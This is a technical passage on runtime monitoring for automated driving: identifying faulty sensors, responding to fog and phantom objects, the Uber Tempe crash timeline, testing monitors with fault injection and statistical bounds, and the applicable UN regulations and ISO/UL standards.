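The two crashes also differ from the pattern in PE22002. Both cars were from 2020, before the model years in that investigation, and both crashes happened at night, whereas many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows. Both cars stopped in a live lane, while those in the complaints slowed for a few seconds and drove on. Tesla told NHTSA that it holds the event data recorder and telematics from the Mesa crash. Those records may show whether the car braked for a reported object or after its driver stopped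 responding.

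## Deciding which problem it is and how to respond

The same disagreement between sensors can have several causes. If the radar reports a car and the camera doesn't, the camera may have missed it, the radar may have produced a phantom, or fog may be hiding a real car from the camera. The vehicle should trust the radar if the camera missed a car, distrust it if the car is a phantom, and slow down if there is fog.

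### Finding the faulty sensor

Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar cover the same stretch of road. The radar and lidar report a car 40 metres ahead, but the camera reports nothing. A monitor that compares the sensors in pairs finds that the camera disagrees with both others, while the radar and lidar agree. If at most one sensor is wrong, it must be the camera, because a faulty radar would disagree with the lidar.

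| Camera–lidar | Camera–radar | Lidar–radar | Explanation if at most one sensor is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagree | Disagree | Agree | Camera |
| Disagree | Agree | Disagree | Lidar |
| Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Radar |
| Disagree | Disagree | Disagree | None; at least two are wrong |
| Disagree | Agree | Agree | None; a comparison has misled the monitor |

The last pattern can arise when the comparison tolerates small differences. If the camera, radar and lidar place a car at 50, 52 and 54 metres and the tolerance is 2.5 metres, only the camera and lidar disagree.

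Antonante and colleagues represent such reasoning as a diagnostic graph. It has a node for each possible fault and each test, and it links each test to the faults that could make it fail. In their smallest example, a camera detector's output conflicts with both a lidar detector's output and the fused result. Five combinations of faults could explain this, but only one involves a single faulty component, the camera detector.

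With only two sensors, a system can detect that they disagree but can't tell which one is wrong, because a fault in either would produce the same disagreement. Engineers can decide in advance to trust the radar over the camera, but the system would then trust the radar even when the radar was faulty.

Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, adapted a theory of computers that test one another to calculate how many faults a perception system can detect. One condition from that theory is easy to apply. If each sensor has one possible fault and each test compares two sensors, a monitor can be sure of identifying up to k faults only if

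k ≤ (number of sensors − 1) / 2

Two sensors therefore can't guarantee that the faulty one will be identified. Three can be enough to identify one faulty sensor, and five can be enough to identify two. The condition assumes that a comparison always fails when exactly one of its two sensors is wrong, but real comparisons sometimes pass in that case.

Identifying the camera as the faulty sensor isn't enough to decide whether the vehicle should brake. Antonante and colleagues use "misdetection" for both phantoms and missed objects, because either one makes the numbers of reported objects differ. The monitor therefore also has to check whether the camera reports more or fewer objects than the other two sensors. If it reports one fewer, it has probably missed something, and if it reports one more, the extra object is probably a phantom.

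### Three ways to weigh the evidence

Antonante and colleagues developed three types of method for finding faults in such a graph. The deterministic method searches for the smallest set of faults that explains every failed test. In the example with three sensors, that set contains only the camera. The method is easy to follow, but it treats all faults as equally likely, and the version they tested did not use information from tests that passed.

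The probabilistic method takes into account how often each fault occurs and how reliable each test is. If a test detects a faulty sensor with probability d and raises a false alarm for a healthy one with probability a, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = product of (1 − d) for each faulty sensor and (1 − a) for each healthy one

Suppose that d is 90% and a is 2%, and that the camera is wrong 5% of the time, the lidar 2% and the radar 1%. If the camera disagrees with both other sensors while those two agree with each other, the probability that only the camera is wrong is 96%. The probability that no sensor is wrong and both disagreements are false alarms is 3.5%.

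The learned method uses a graph neural network, which passes information between neighbouring nodes and learns from simulated drives which faults go with which test results. Engineers don't have to choose a formula for the tests, but it is harder to find out why the network selected a particular fault.

### When two sensors are wrong together

Suppose fog prevents the camera and the lidar from detecting a car 70 metres ahead, but the radar still detects it. A majority vote among the three sensors would reject the radar detection, even though it is correct.

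The probabilistic method makes the same mistake. With the numbers above, it gives a probability of 81% that only the radar is wrong and less than 0.1% that the camera and the lidar are both wrong. This happens because, in the formula, two faulty sensors fail their comparison 99% of the time, but two sensors that miss the same car agree perfectly.

This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components that were supposed to check each other. A shared clock, power supply, roof rack or set of training data can have the same effect. Antonante and colleagues give the example of two classifiers trained on similar data that assign the same wrong label. Adding a second camera wouldn't help in the fog, because the radar would then be outvoted three to one.

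Engineers can instead add the shared cause to the graph as a separate fault. If fog that hides distant cars from both the camera and the lidar has a prior probability of 1%, the explanations "fog" and "faulty radar" become about equally likely in this example. The system can then use a visibility estimate to choose between them. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) compares sensor layouts for driverless vehicles with a formula that adds up the contributions of overlapping sensors, and it also warns that shared causes need a separate model.

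### What the simulation showed

Antonante and colleagues tested their methods in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The camera, lidar and radar detectors each produced a list of objects, and a fusion module combined their results into a fourth. Every 0.3 seconds, 18 tests compared these lists in pairs for differences in the number, position and class of objects. The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck and two turkeys on the road. The table gives the results for 165 test samples.

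| Method | Accuracy in identifying faults | Accuracy in detecting that something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | 93.3% | 76.7% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 76.7% |
| Always suspect the less trusted sensor | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Deterministic | 91.1% | 89.1% |
| Suspect everything in a failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% |

The fixed order of trust identified faults almost as accurately as the probabilistic method, and the gap of one percentage point means little with so few samples. Both accuracies were high in large part because many possible faults were absent, and correctly ruling these out counts towards accuracy. The probabilistic method's precision was 85.2% and its recall 67.1%, so it missed about a third of the faults that were present.

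The simple rules were better at detecting problems because they raise an alarm whenever any test fails, while the probabilistic method sometimes classified a failed test as a false alarm. A vehicle could therefore use a simple rule to raise the alarm and the probabilistic method to choose a response.

In another scenario, the car hit a deer crossing the road. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, and the monitor correctly identified the camera's error 7.2 seconds before the collision. At 8.4 m/s, the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. The alarm then stopped for a few metres because the deer had left the radar's field of view and both the camera and the lidar missed it. A vehicle that took the end of the alarm to mean the road was clear would have accelerated towards the deer.

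Antonante and colleagues repeated the scenario ten times in different light and weather, including fog. The monitor gave 7.5 seconds of warning on average and raised no false alarms. All these results come from simulation, and the monitor did not choose a response.

*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a later study also from MIT, addresses that choice. It uses the detected fault to construct a plausible alternative scene, such as one with a car that the camera missed, and compares the risk of the planned path in the original and alternative scenes. Missing a car behind a concrete barrier changes the risk little, but a small position error can change it a lot if it moves a cyclist into the vehicle's lane. On the driving dataset nuPlan, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was twice that of the best existing method in the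 comparison. The method depends on a monitor detecting the fault, so it can't help with an error that all the sensors share.

### One fog bank, three alarms

A driverless truck is travelling at 100 km/h when visibility begins to fall by 20 metres per second. Its ODD monitor reports an exit when visibility drops below 304 metres, the limit from the earlier truck example, including its safety margin. The lidar range and highest safe speed in the table come from the earlier formulas for fog and stopping distance.

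| Time | Visibility | Lidar range | Highest safe speed | New alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 600 m | 113 m | 101 km/h | None |
| 3 s | 540 m | 109 m | 99 km/h | Sensor range too short for the current speed |
| 15 s | 300 m | 85 m | 87 km/h | Outside the ODD |
| 25 s | 100 m | 48 m | 64 km/h | Possible phantom 15 m ahead |

The planner uses the sensor alarm to set the truck's maximum speed. Slowing from 100 to 64 km/h over the remaining 22 seconds takes less than 0.5 m/s² of braking, which passengers in a car behind would hardly notice. If the truck reacted only to the ODD alarm, it would drive too fast for its lidar for 12 seconds. The ODD alarm means that the trip has to end. Without it, the truck could continue at 64 km/h indefinitely in conditions in which nobody has shown it to be safe.

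The object alarm concerns a cluster of lidar points that may only be dense fog, and the estimate of sensor range helps to tell whether it is. At 15 metres an object keeps 64% of its contrast in this fog, so the camera should still detect a car, and an empty camera image is good evidence that the points are fog. At 70 metres only 12% of the contrast remains, and neither the camera nor the lidar can detect a car. If neither detects anything at that distance, that is very weak evidence that nothing is there. If the radar detects something there, the truck should treat it as real.

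The alarms can also come in a different order. A weather service may report fog before the truck reaches it, so the ODD alarm comes first. If the fog bank has a sharp edge, its front may return enough laser light to look like a wall, so the object alarm comes first. If the monitor then removes the "wall" from the object list and marks the road as clear, the truck enters the fog at full speed. The monitor should therefore trigger a check for fog whenever it removes many weak, close lidar points.

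### Matching the response to the cause

| Problem | Suitable response | Risk if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **One faulty sensor** | Give it less weight or drop it | The vehicle discards the sensor that was right |
| **Shorter sensor range** | Reduce speed until the vehicle can stop within the range | An overestimated range leaves too little room to stop |
| **ODD limit close or crossed** | Leave at the next exit, hand over to a person, or stop in a suitable place | The trip ends for no reason |
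| **Too few working sensors to continue** | Minimal risk manoeuvre with those that remain | The vehicle stops where it obstructs others |
| **Doubtful object ahead** | Brake gently and check | If the object is real, less distance remains for hard braking |

When the diagnosis is uncertain, giving a sensor less weight is safer than dropping it. If a lidar measures 50 metres with a typical error of 0.5 metres and a radar measures 56 metres with an error of 1 metre, weighting each by the inverse square of its error gives a combined estimate of 51.2 metres. If the monitor suspects the lidar and raises its assumed error to 2 metres, the estimate moves to 54.8 metres. The lidar still contributes a little, and the vehicle can restore its weight if the radar turns out to be wrong.

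Averaging makes no sense when one sensor reports a pedestrian and the other reports an empty road. The vehicle then has to allow for both possibilities.

Dropping a sensor also weakens the monitor. A vehicle that loses one of its three sensors can still detect a conflict between the remaining two, but it can no longer identify which is wrong. This is a good reason for it to slow down or finish its trip soon, even if it can drive well enough on two sensors.

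Ferreira and Fallahi distinguish three policies after a fault: drive on normally, drive on with reduced capability, or carry out only a minimal risk manoeuvre. Each policy requires different equipment to be working and enough sensor coverage in each direction. For instance, a truck with good front sensors may be able to stop in its lane, but if it has lost its right-hand sensors, it may be unable to check the lane beside it and move safely to the hard shoulder.

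The response should also depend on how much warning the vehicle has. The test vehicle in the Tempe crash, described below, relied on its operator to take over both at the edge of its mapped area and after a sensor error, but the procedures differed. It warned the operator before reaching the map boundary, then sounded a second alert and slowed gradually if the operator did nothing. After a sensor error, it alerted the operator only when the system switched off.

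Nor does a correct diagnosis guarantee the right response, as Waymo's flooded road showed.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stationary vehicle is safe only if others can avoid it. In fog with 100 metres of visibility, a driver approaching at 100 km/h who needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² travels

27.8 × 1.5 + 27.8² / (2 × 6) ≈ 106 m

before stopping. That driver would hit a truck standing in the lane. If the truck kept moving at 64 km/h, the driver would only have to lose 36 km/h, and the gap would shrink by about 23 metres before the two speeds matched. The truck in the fog should therefore keep moving slowly until it reaches a lay-by or an exit, provided its remaining sensors allow that speed. If it can no longer detect obstacles at all, it has to stop, even in the lane.

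Tunnels, level crossings, blind bends and the lanes in front of a fire station are also bad places to stop. A map can mark them so that the planner can choose whether to stop before one or drive through it. The planner must choose early, because a vehicle that has lost its position can't use the map to find a better place.

A vehicle that has stopped safely may also be unable to continue without human help. Hans and Walter (2025) call such vehicles "stranded" in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*. A remote assistant can suggest a path or interpret a sign while the automated system still drives, but Hans and Walter argue that the vehicle usually has to stop before the assistant can help. Stopping can block traffic at roadworks or an accident. A remote driver can take over while the vehicle is moving, but needs a fast and stable data connection, which can also fail. Hans works for Vay, a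 company that provides remote driving, and the paper offers no crash data on either method. Its point about stopping still matters for monitoring, because a monitor that raises many false alarms would strand many vehicles.

### The cost of braking and the cost of not braking

If p is the probability that a reported object is real, the expected cost of each mistake is

- ignoring the object: p × M
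- braking hard: (1 − p) × B

where M is the harm from hitting a real object and B is the average harm from braking for a phantom, including the chance of a rear-end collision. The vehicle should brake if

p > B / (B + M)

If the harm of hitting a person (M) is 100 and the harm of an unnecessary stop (B) is 2, the vehicle should brake when the probability that the person is real (p) is above about 2%. The threshold is low because hitting someone is so much worse than stopping unnecessarily. If a motorcycle is following closely, B may rise to 20, which would raise the threshold to about 17%.

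The vehicle's third option is to brake gently while it collects more evidence. Suppose the loss from this is 0.1 if the object is a phantom and 5 if it is real, because hard braking then starts later.

| Probability that the object is real | Ignore | Brake gently and check | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | **0.05** | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 5.0 | **0.35** | 1.9 |
| 50% | 50 | 2.6 | **1.0** |

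With these invented penalties, gentle braking is the best choice when the probability that the object is real is between about 0.1% and 28%, a range that would include many doubtful objects. It is useful only while there is time to check. If the object is so close that a delay would usually lead to a collision, the penalty for checking a real object may be 60 instead of 5. Gentle braking is then the best choice only up to about 3%, and above that the vehicle should brake hard at once.

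The calculation depends on p being roughly right. A monitor that treats repeated radar echoes as independent evidence, or a missing lidar return in fog as proof that the road is empty, may get p wrong by a factor of a hundred. Mistaking a real object for a phantom usually does more harm than the reverse, so a filter should need stronger evidence to delete an object than to keep it.

### The suppressed second in Tempe

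On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a modified Volvo with an experimental ADS, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the impact from the vehicle's data.

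| Time before impact | Classification | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object, assumed to be stationary | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | None |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle, not in the car's path | None |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle, in the car's path | Holds back braking for one second |
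| 0.2 s | Bicycle, in the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |

The vehicle reported no sensor failure, and the speed, route and weather were within Uber's test limits, which allowed driving at night. There was therefore little to trigger a sensor or ODD monitor. There was also nothing to trigger a phantom check, because radar and lidar had both detected something solid. The system kept changing its classification of the object and discarded the object's earlier positions each time, so it failed to predict that the pedestrian would walk into the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

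Uber had introduced the one-second delay, called action suppression, because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The delay applied when avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but received no alert when the second began. If braking within the limits still could not prevent the collision after the delay, the system would only slow the car gradually, even though hard braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

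The worry about rear-end collisions had some basis. Between September 2016 and the crash, Uber's test vehicles had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test vehicle. That count doesn't show how often unnecessary braking was the cause.

The NTSB's speeds allow a rough estimate of how much the one second of suppression raised the impact speed. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began and was already slowing slightly for a planned turn. If it had started emergency braking at once within its own limits, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 30 mph (49 km/h) instead of 39 mph (63 km/h). With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash (20 m/s³), the speed would have been roughly 22 mph (35 km/h). Both figures ignore the delay in the brakes themselves. Removing the suppression alone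 would probably not have prevented the collision, but it could have made it much less severe.

Braking earlier would have helped more. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact, almost exactly the distance it needed to stop if it braked at 4 m/s². The system did not yet expect a collision, but an object beside the car's lane had changed classification several times in a second. That was a good reason to start slowing down, because braking gently while checking has little downside in this situation.

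The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone, not suppression. An attentive operator, it found, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be reasonable in an experimental system that produces false alarms, but found that withholding hard braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

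Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in automated mode, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with that system active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulated sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse.

After the crash, Uber kept the Volvo system active, retained an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and shortened the suppression in steps before removing it. The company reported no increase in hard braking for false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h), down from 45 mph (72 km/h) before the crash, so this doesn't show how often the vehicle would have braked for phantoms at the old speed.

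## Testing whether a monitor works

Many test results for monitors, like Uber's report of no increase in hard braking, are hard to interpret. A tester can learn little from the number of alarms without also knowing what counts as an error, how long the vehicle drove and in which conditions.

### Four measures

According to Ferreira and colleagues, a monitor should keep the system out of dangerous states while leaving it available as much as possible. Four measures describe how well it does both.

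| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| **Missed-alarm rate** | Problems that end without an alarm, divided by all problems |
| **False alarms per hour** | Separate alarms with nothing wrong, divided by the hours driven without a problem |
| **Detection latency** | Time of the alarm minus the time at which the problem began |
| **Timely share** | Problems with an alarm early enough for a safe response, divided by all problems |

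Suppose the shuttle's front camera freezes when an obstacle is 50 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the shuttle needs about 24 metres to stop, so the alarm must come within 26 metres, or 1.9 seconds, of the freeze (ignoring delays in the planner and brakes). In 100 such trials, the monitor raises an alarm after 0.5 seconds in 60 trials, after 3 seconds in 35, and never in 5. The missed-alarm rate is 5%. The alarm comes in time in only 60% of trials, even though the average latency of the 95 alarms is 1.4 seconds, which is below the 1.9-second limit.

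The time a monitor has to detect a problem depends on how the vehicle will respond. Mehmed's *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* (2020) describes a monitor that checks whether the planned path would hit an obstacle or leave the road. The thesis also estimates how far ahead this monitor must predict for the vehicle to still have time for an emergency action.

To measure latency, testers also have to agree on when a problem starts, which is harder for dirt that builds up gradually than for a cable that breaks. One sensible choice is to measure from the moment the sensor's remaining range falls below the vehicle's stopping distance. If the monitor can predict an ODD exit, the alarm should come before the exit, so the latency should be negative.

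### Why accuracy per frame misleads

In a one-hour recording at ten frames per second, a ten-second fault affects 100 of 36,000 frames. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right in 99.7% of the frames, which is higher than the 99.0% for a monitor that flags every faulty frame and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

At 10 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame gives 360 alarmed frames in an hour without faults. These could be 360 separate alarms or one alarm lasting 36 seconds, which would affect a trip very differently. Testers should therefore count separate alarms and report how long they last.

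Requiring three alarmed frames in a row reduces false alarms far less when errors persist across frames than when they are independent. With independent errors, this rule gives one false alarm about every 28 hours, as in the earlier residual test. If each false frame instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another, because the same patch of glare is still there, the 360 false frames per hour form about 36 bursts averaging ten frames. Of these bursts, 81% last at least three frames, so the rule gives about 29 false alarms per hour.

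False alarms can also be mistaken for detections. If a monitor flags 1% of frames at random, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one frame during a ten-second fault recorded at 10 frames per second. To avoid counting these coincidences as detections, testers can run each recording with and without the fault and check whether the alarm appears only when the fault is present.

Research papers often report the share of bad inputs that a monitor catches when it accepts 95% of the good ones, a measure that Ferreira and colleagues include in their list. At ten frames per second, such a monitor would reject 1,800 good frames per hour, so it can do well on this measure and still be unusable on the road.

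### Injecting faults and blocking sensors

Testers can insert a known fault into a recorded drive and measure the monitor's response:

1. Choose a fault and its size, such as a repeated image or a lidar yaw error of 0.5 degrees.
2. Insert it at a random time, so that the monitor can't benefit from a fixed pattern.
3. Replay the same drive without the fault.
4. Vary the size, duration, speed and scene to find where the monitor stops detecting the fault.
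5. Repeat the most important cases with real hardware.

The last step matters because software usually inserts the fault after the data have left the sensor, which skips the sensor's own electronics and can produce unrealistic data. For example, turning a lidar on its bracket changes which surfaces the laser can reach, and rotating the recorded points doesn't reproduce that change.

Testers can also physically block a sensor to check a monitor's estimate of its range. A film that lets 70% of the light through in each direction should reduce the range of the lidar in the earlier example from 200 to 140 metres. Testers can place suitable targets at 130 and 150 metres and compare the monitor's estimate with what the lidar detects. They should also use real mud and ice, which block a sensor less evenly than film, and drive with a clean sensor past harmless scenes that resemble degradation, such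 as a snow-covered field.

The choice of faults affects how useful a monitor test is. Mehmed proposes judging monitors by how well they handle faults related to different classes of real accidents. This focuses testing on faults that can cause harm, but accident records contain few examples of faults in new kinds of sensor.

### Crossing the ODD boundary on purpose

A boundary test starts inside the ODD, crosses one limit at a known time and then returns. On a test track, a sprinkler system could raise the rain from 3 to 9 mm per hour, past the truck's limit of 7.7 mm per hour. Testers record when the monitor reports the exit, how often its result changes near the limit, and whether the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition. They should include both slow and sudden crossings, because a monitor that extrapolates a trend may handle only the slow ones. Switching off the visibility estimate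 during a trial shows whether the monitor correctly reports "unknown".

For a mapped boundary, the distance left when the alarm sounds is a more useful measure than latency. The truck in the earlier handover example needed a request about 374 metres before the limit, so an alarm at 200 metres would be correct but too late.

Conditions missing from the written limits need a separate test. People who didn't design the monitor should choose these conditions, since the designers will tend to pick ones they have already considered. Ferreira and colleagues describe two common ways to create unfamiliar test images: taking them from another dataset with different object classes, or withholding some classes from the training data. Both provide thousands of tests with little effort. With a second dataset, however, a monitor may respond to a different camera or city, and the test will count this as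 recognising a new object.

### Empty roads and black cars

To test a phantom check, engineers need places that are known to be empty but where the perception system still reports an object. A metal barrier on a bend, the shadow of a bridge or spray behind a lorry can cause such a phantom. Testers have to confirm that the space is empty without relying on the sensors under test, for example by using a surveyed reference lidar or driving another vehicle through it. They should count trials in which no phantom appears separately, because those trials don't show whether the check would have removed one.

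Each empty scene needs a matching scene with a real, hard-to-detect object where the phantom appeared, such as a black car or a child-sized dummy in dark clothes. Suppose a filter removes the phantom in 95 of 100 empty scenes but also removes the real object in 20 of the 100 matching scenes. Reporting only the first figure would make a dangerous filter seem excellent. Both scenes in a pair should also have the same light, weather and distance, because otherwise the filter might tell them apart by those differences instead of by the object.

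### Simulation, recordings and the track

| Method | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation** | How alarms change the vehicle's behaviour in repeatable scenes with known ground truth | Whether real sensors fail in the same way |
| **Recorded data** | False alarms in real traffic with real sensor noise | How the drive would have continued after an alarm |
| **Track tests** | Latency and braking with real hardware | How the monitor performs across the variety of public roads |

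Simulation is useful because the same scene can run with and without the monitor. Ferreira and colleagues describe three measures for this comparison: safety gain, residual hazard and availability loss. For example, if a vehicle crashes in 40 of 1,000 simulated drives without the monitor and in 12 with it, the safety gain is 28 fewer crashes and the residual hazard is the remaining 12. Those 12 include any crashes caused by the monitor's braking. If the monitor also stops the vehicle needlessly in 25 drives, those stops are the availability loss.

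Testing on stored images can be too optimistic. Ferreira and colleagues cite a study in which simulated driving revealed safety violations that offline tests had missed. One likely reason is that an error in a moving vehicle changes its path, and so what its cameras record next, while the images in a stored drive stay the same.

Simulation can overstate a monitor's performance in other ways, since simulated fog scatters light only as its programmers specified. Engineers can check for this by repeating some track tests in simulation. If the monitor raises an alarm after 0.4 seconds on the track but 0.1 seconds in the simulator, the simulated latencies need correction before engineers use them to calculate a safe speed.

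### What 300 successes prove

In a simulation of an aircraft taxiing, a monitor prevented every case in which a neural network would have steered the aircraft off the runway, according to Ferreira and colleagues. How much such a perfect result proves depends on the number of independent trials. If the true missed-alarm rate is p, the chance of 300 detections in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

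p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A useful shortcut is 3 divided by the number of trials. Supporting a bound of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. A single miss in 300 trials raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. (The 368 recordings mentioned earlier for a 1% limit come from the same calculation with a stricter confidence level.)

Similarly, a fleet has to drive about 3,000 hours without a false alarm to support a claim of less than one per 1,000 hours. Twenty vehicles that each drive ten hours a day would need 15 days.

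The trials must also be independent. If testers insert the same fault 30 times at each of ten locations, and the location alone determines the outcome, they have only ten independent trials, and the bound is 26% rather than 1%. New places, vehicles and weather add more information than repeated frames from one drive.

Even independent trials can give a misleading accuracy if their mix of cases is unrealistic. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94% on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% on 100 cats and 900 dogs. With a realistic ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, it is 90.7%. Likewise, if a sensor monitor catches nearly every broken cable but misses many cases of slow drift, its measured detection rate depends on the mix of these faults in the test.

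Wiesbrock proposes describing the ODD as a set of categories, each with a probability, and drawing test cases in proportion to those probabilities. Engineers should keep dividing a category until the failure rate is about the same throughout it. Wiesbrock admits that this can hardly be done systematically, but argues that even a rough model of the frequencies is better than none.

Proportional sampling can miss rare but dangerous conditions. If heavy snow makes up 0.1% of driving, there is a 74% chance that 300 randomly drawn trials contain none. Engineers can instead run enough trials in snow to measure the missed-alarm rate there, then weight the results by real-world frequency when combining them. They should still report the rate for snow separately, because the overall rate can be low even when the rate in snow is high.

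### Faults that nobody tested

The 1% bound covers only the kinds of fault in the test. Suppose that 5% of the faults on the road are of other kinds, and that the monitor might miss all of them. The bound on the overall missed-alarm rate is then

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100% ≈ 6%

More trials with the known faults can't bring this below 5%. Reducing it requires new kinds of test, or evidence that the untested faults are rarer or easier to detect.

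The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough probability that the next fault will be of a new kind. If a fleet has recorded 200 faults, and six kinds have occurred exactly once, that probability is about 6/200, or 3%. The result depends on how finely engineers divide the faults into kinds. It also leaves out faults that nobody noticed, which may be the kind that the monitor can't detect.

### What the regulations require

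UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, an ADS for motorways that may ask its driver to take over. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (United Nations treaty record, 2020). *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) allows speeds up to 130 km/h and defines a self-check that continuously tests for system failures and checks the sensors' detection range. The system's maximum operating speed depends on what its sensors can do in the current conditions, much like the range-based speed limit derived earlier for a dirty or fogged lidar.

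Under the regulation, the failure of one sensor counts as severe only if something else also affects safe operation. Events such as bad weather, roadworks and missing lane markings require the system to send a request to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond, the system has to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre.

The definitions don't mention phantom objects, but the regulation also forbids the system from causing reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions. This rule could cover a rear-end collision after the vehicle brakes for a phantom object, though it doesn't directly limit how often the vehicle may brake for one.

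The European Commission requires the driving system of a fully automated vehicle in the EU to diagnose its own faults and assess whether it can still perform the whole driving task. The system must carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre if it can't, or if the vehicle reaches an ODD boundary. In the original 2022 text, the requirements for normal driving, ODD boundaries and failures set no limit on false detections. The manufacturer defines the criteria for acceptable remaining risk, taking into account accident data and the performance of careful human drivers where available.

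The newer UN rules exist in two versions, under separate international agreements. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN vehicle forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on 24 June 2026. The regulation doesn't bind manufacturers directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process to incorporate it, and can give written notice if it finds that it can't.

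The other version, provisionally numbered 185, is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties of the draft on 30 July. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. The secretary of the UN working party expects it to enter into force in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

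Both versions rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a safety argument and the evidence for it) and reports from the road than on fixed tests with pass/fail criteria. Japan's representative described the drafts this way in March 2026, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This approach has a clear advantage for monitors, because engineers could tune a monitor to pass a short list of known fault tests. However, two manufacturers may define a missed alarm differently, so approval alone won't show which monitor is better.

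Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the March draft, quotes a requirement that the ADS detect and respond to relevant objects and events. This clearly covers missed objects. A phantom is not a relevant object, so it fits better under the draft's separate requirement that the system's driving behaviour not cause a collision.

The response to an ODD exit was still under discussion in the spring. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected to draft guidance that could have set a lower standard for features without a user ready to take over. It proposed that features with and without such a user should both aim to stop in a safe location after an ODD exit. This matters most for vehicles without a driver, where nobody can correct a bad choice of location. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the guidance explains the requirements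 without adding obligations.

### What the standards add

Standards are usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but manufacturers can use them to support a safety case. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, a US standard, covers the safety case for an autonomous product as a whole.

| Standard | Sensor failure | ODD exit | Phantom objects |
|---|---|---|---|
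| **ISO 26262** | Its main subject | Outside its main subject | Only if a malfunction causes them |
| **ISO 21448** | Leaves malfunctions to ISO 26262 | Covers conditions that trigger a functional insufficiency | Covers them, as in its road-sign example |
| **ISO/PAS 8800** | Covers malfunctions of AI components | Covers conditions in which an AI component performs poorly | Covers them as errors of an AI component |
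| **UL 4600** | Part of the safety case | Part of the safety case | Part of the safety case, as perception errors |

ISO 26262 provides the clearest limit on latency. It defines the "fault tolerant time interval" as the time between a fault and the hazardous event it would cause if no safety mechanism reacted. Detection and response together have to fit within this interval. In the shuttle example, the interval was the time until the frozen camera made a collision unavoidable, plus braking time. The same calculation would work for a phantom or an ODD exit, but it is harder to say when those problems begin.

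ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and developers have to reduce the risk from both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Fault injection helps with the known scenarios, but evidence about the unknown ones has to come largely from exploratory tests and driving on public roads.

Under UL 4600, a developer chooses what to claim about a monitor, supports those claims with evidence and tracks whether they remain true in use. The standard does not set a pass mark, and whether the result is convincing depends on the measures chosen and on how critically an assessor examines them.

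### Counting errors on public roads

Field data can show whether a monitor performs as well on the road as it did in tests. Developers check this with safety performance indicators, which are measured values with limits taken from the safety case. The draft guidance for the new UN rules also includes them, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*. Useful indicators for a monitor include false alarms per 1,000 hours, the share of known faults with a timely alarm, and the share of ODD exits that end in a minimal risk condition. The snowfall safety argument described earlier uses such indicators.

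False alarms are the easiest errors to count because each one leaves a record, although a person still has to decide whether something was wrong. Missed alarms leave no such record, so engineers have to find them through other evidence, such as a collision, hard braking, a remote operator's intervention or a random sample of recordings. Ferreira and colleagues recommend checking recorded data periodically, because a monitor can get worse as roads and traffic change.

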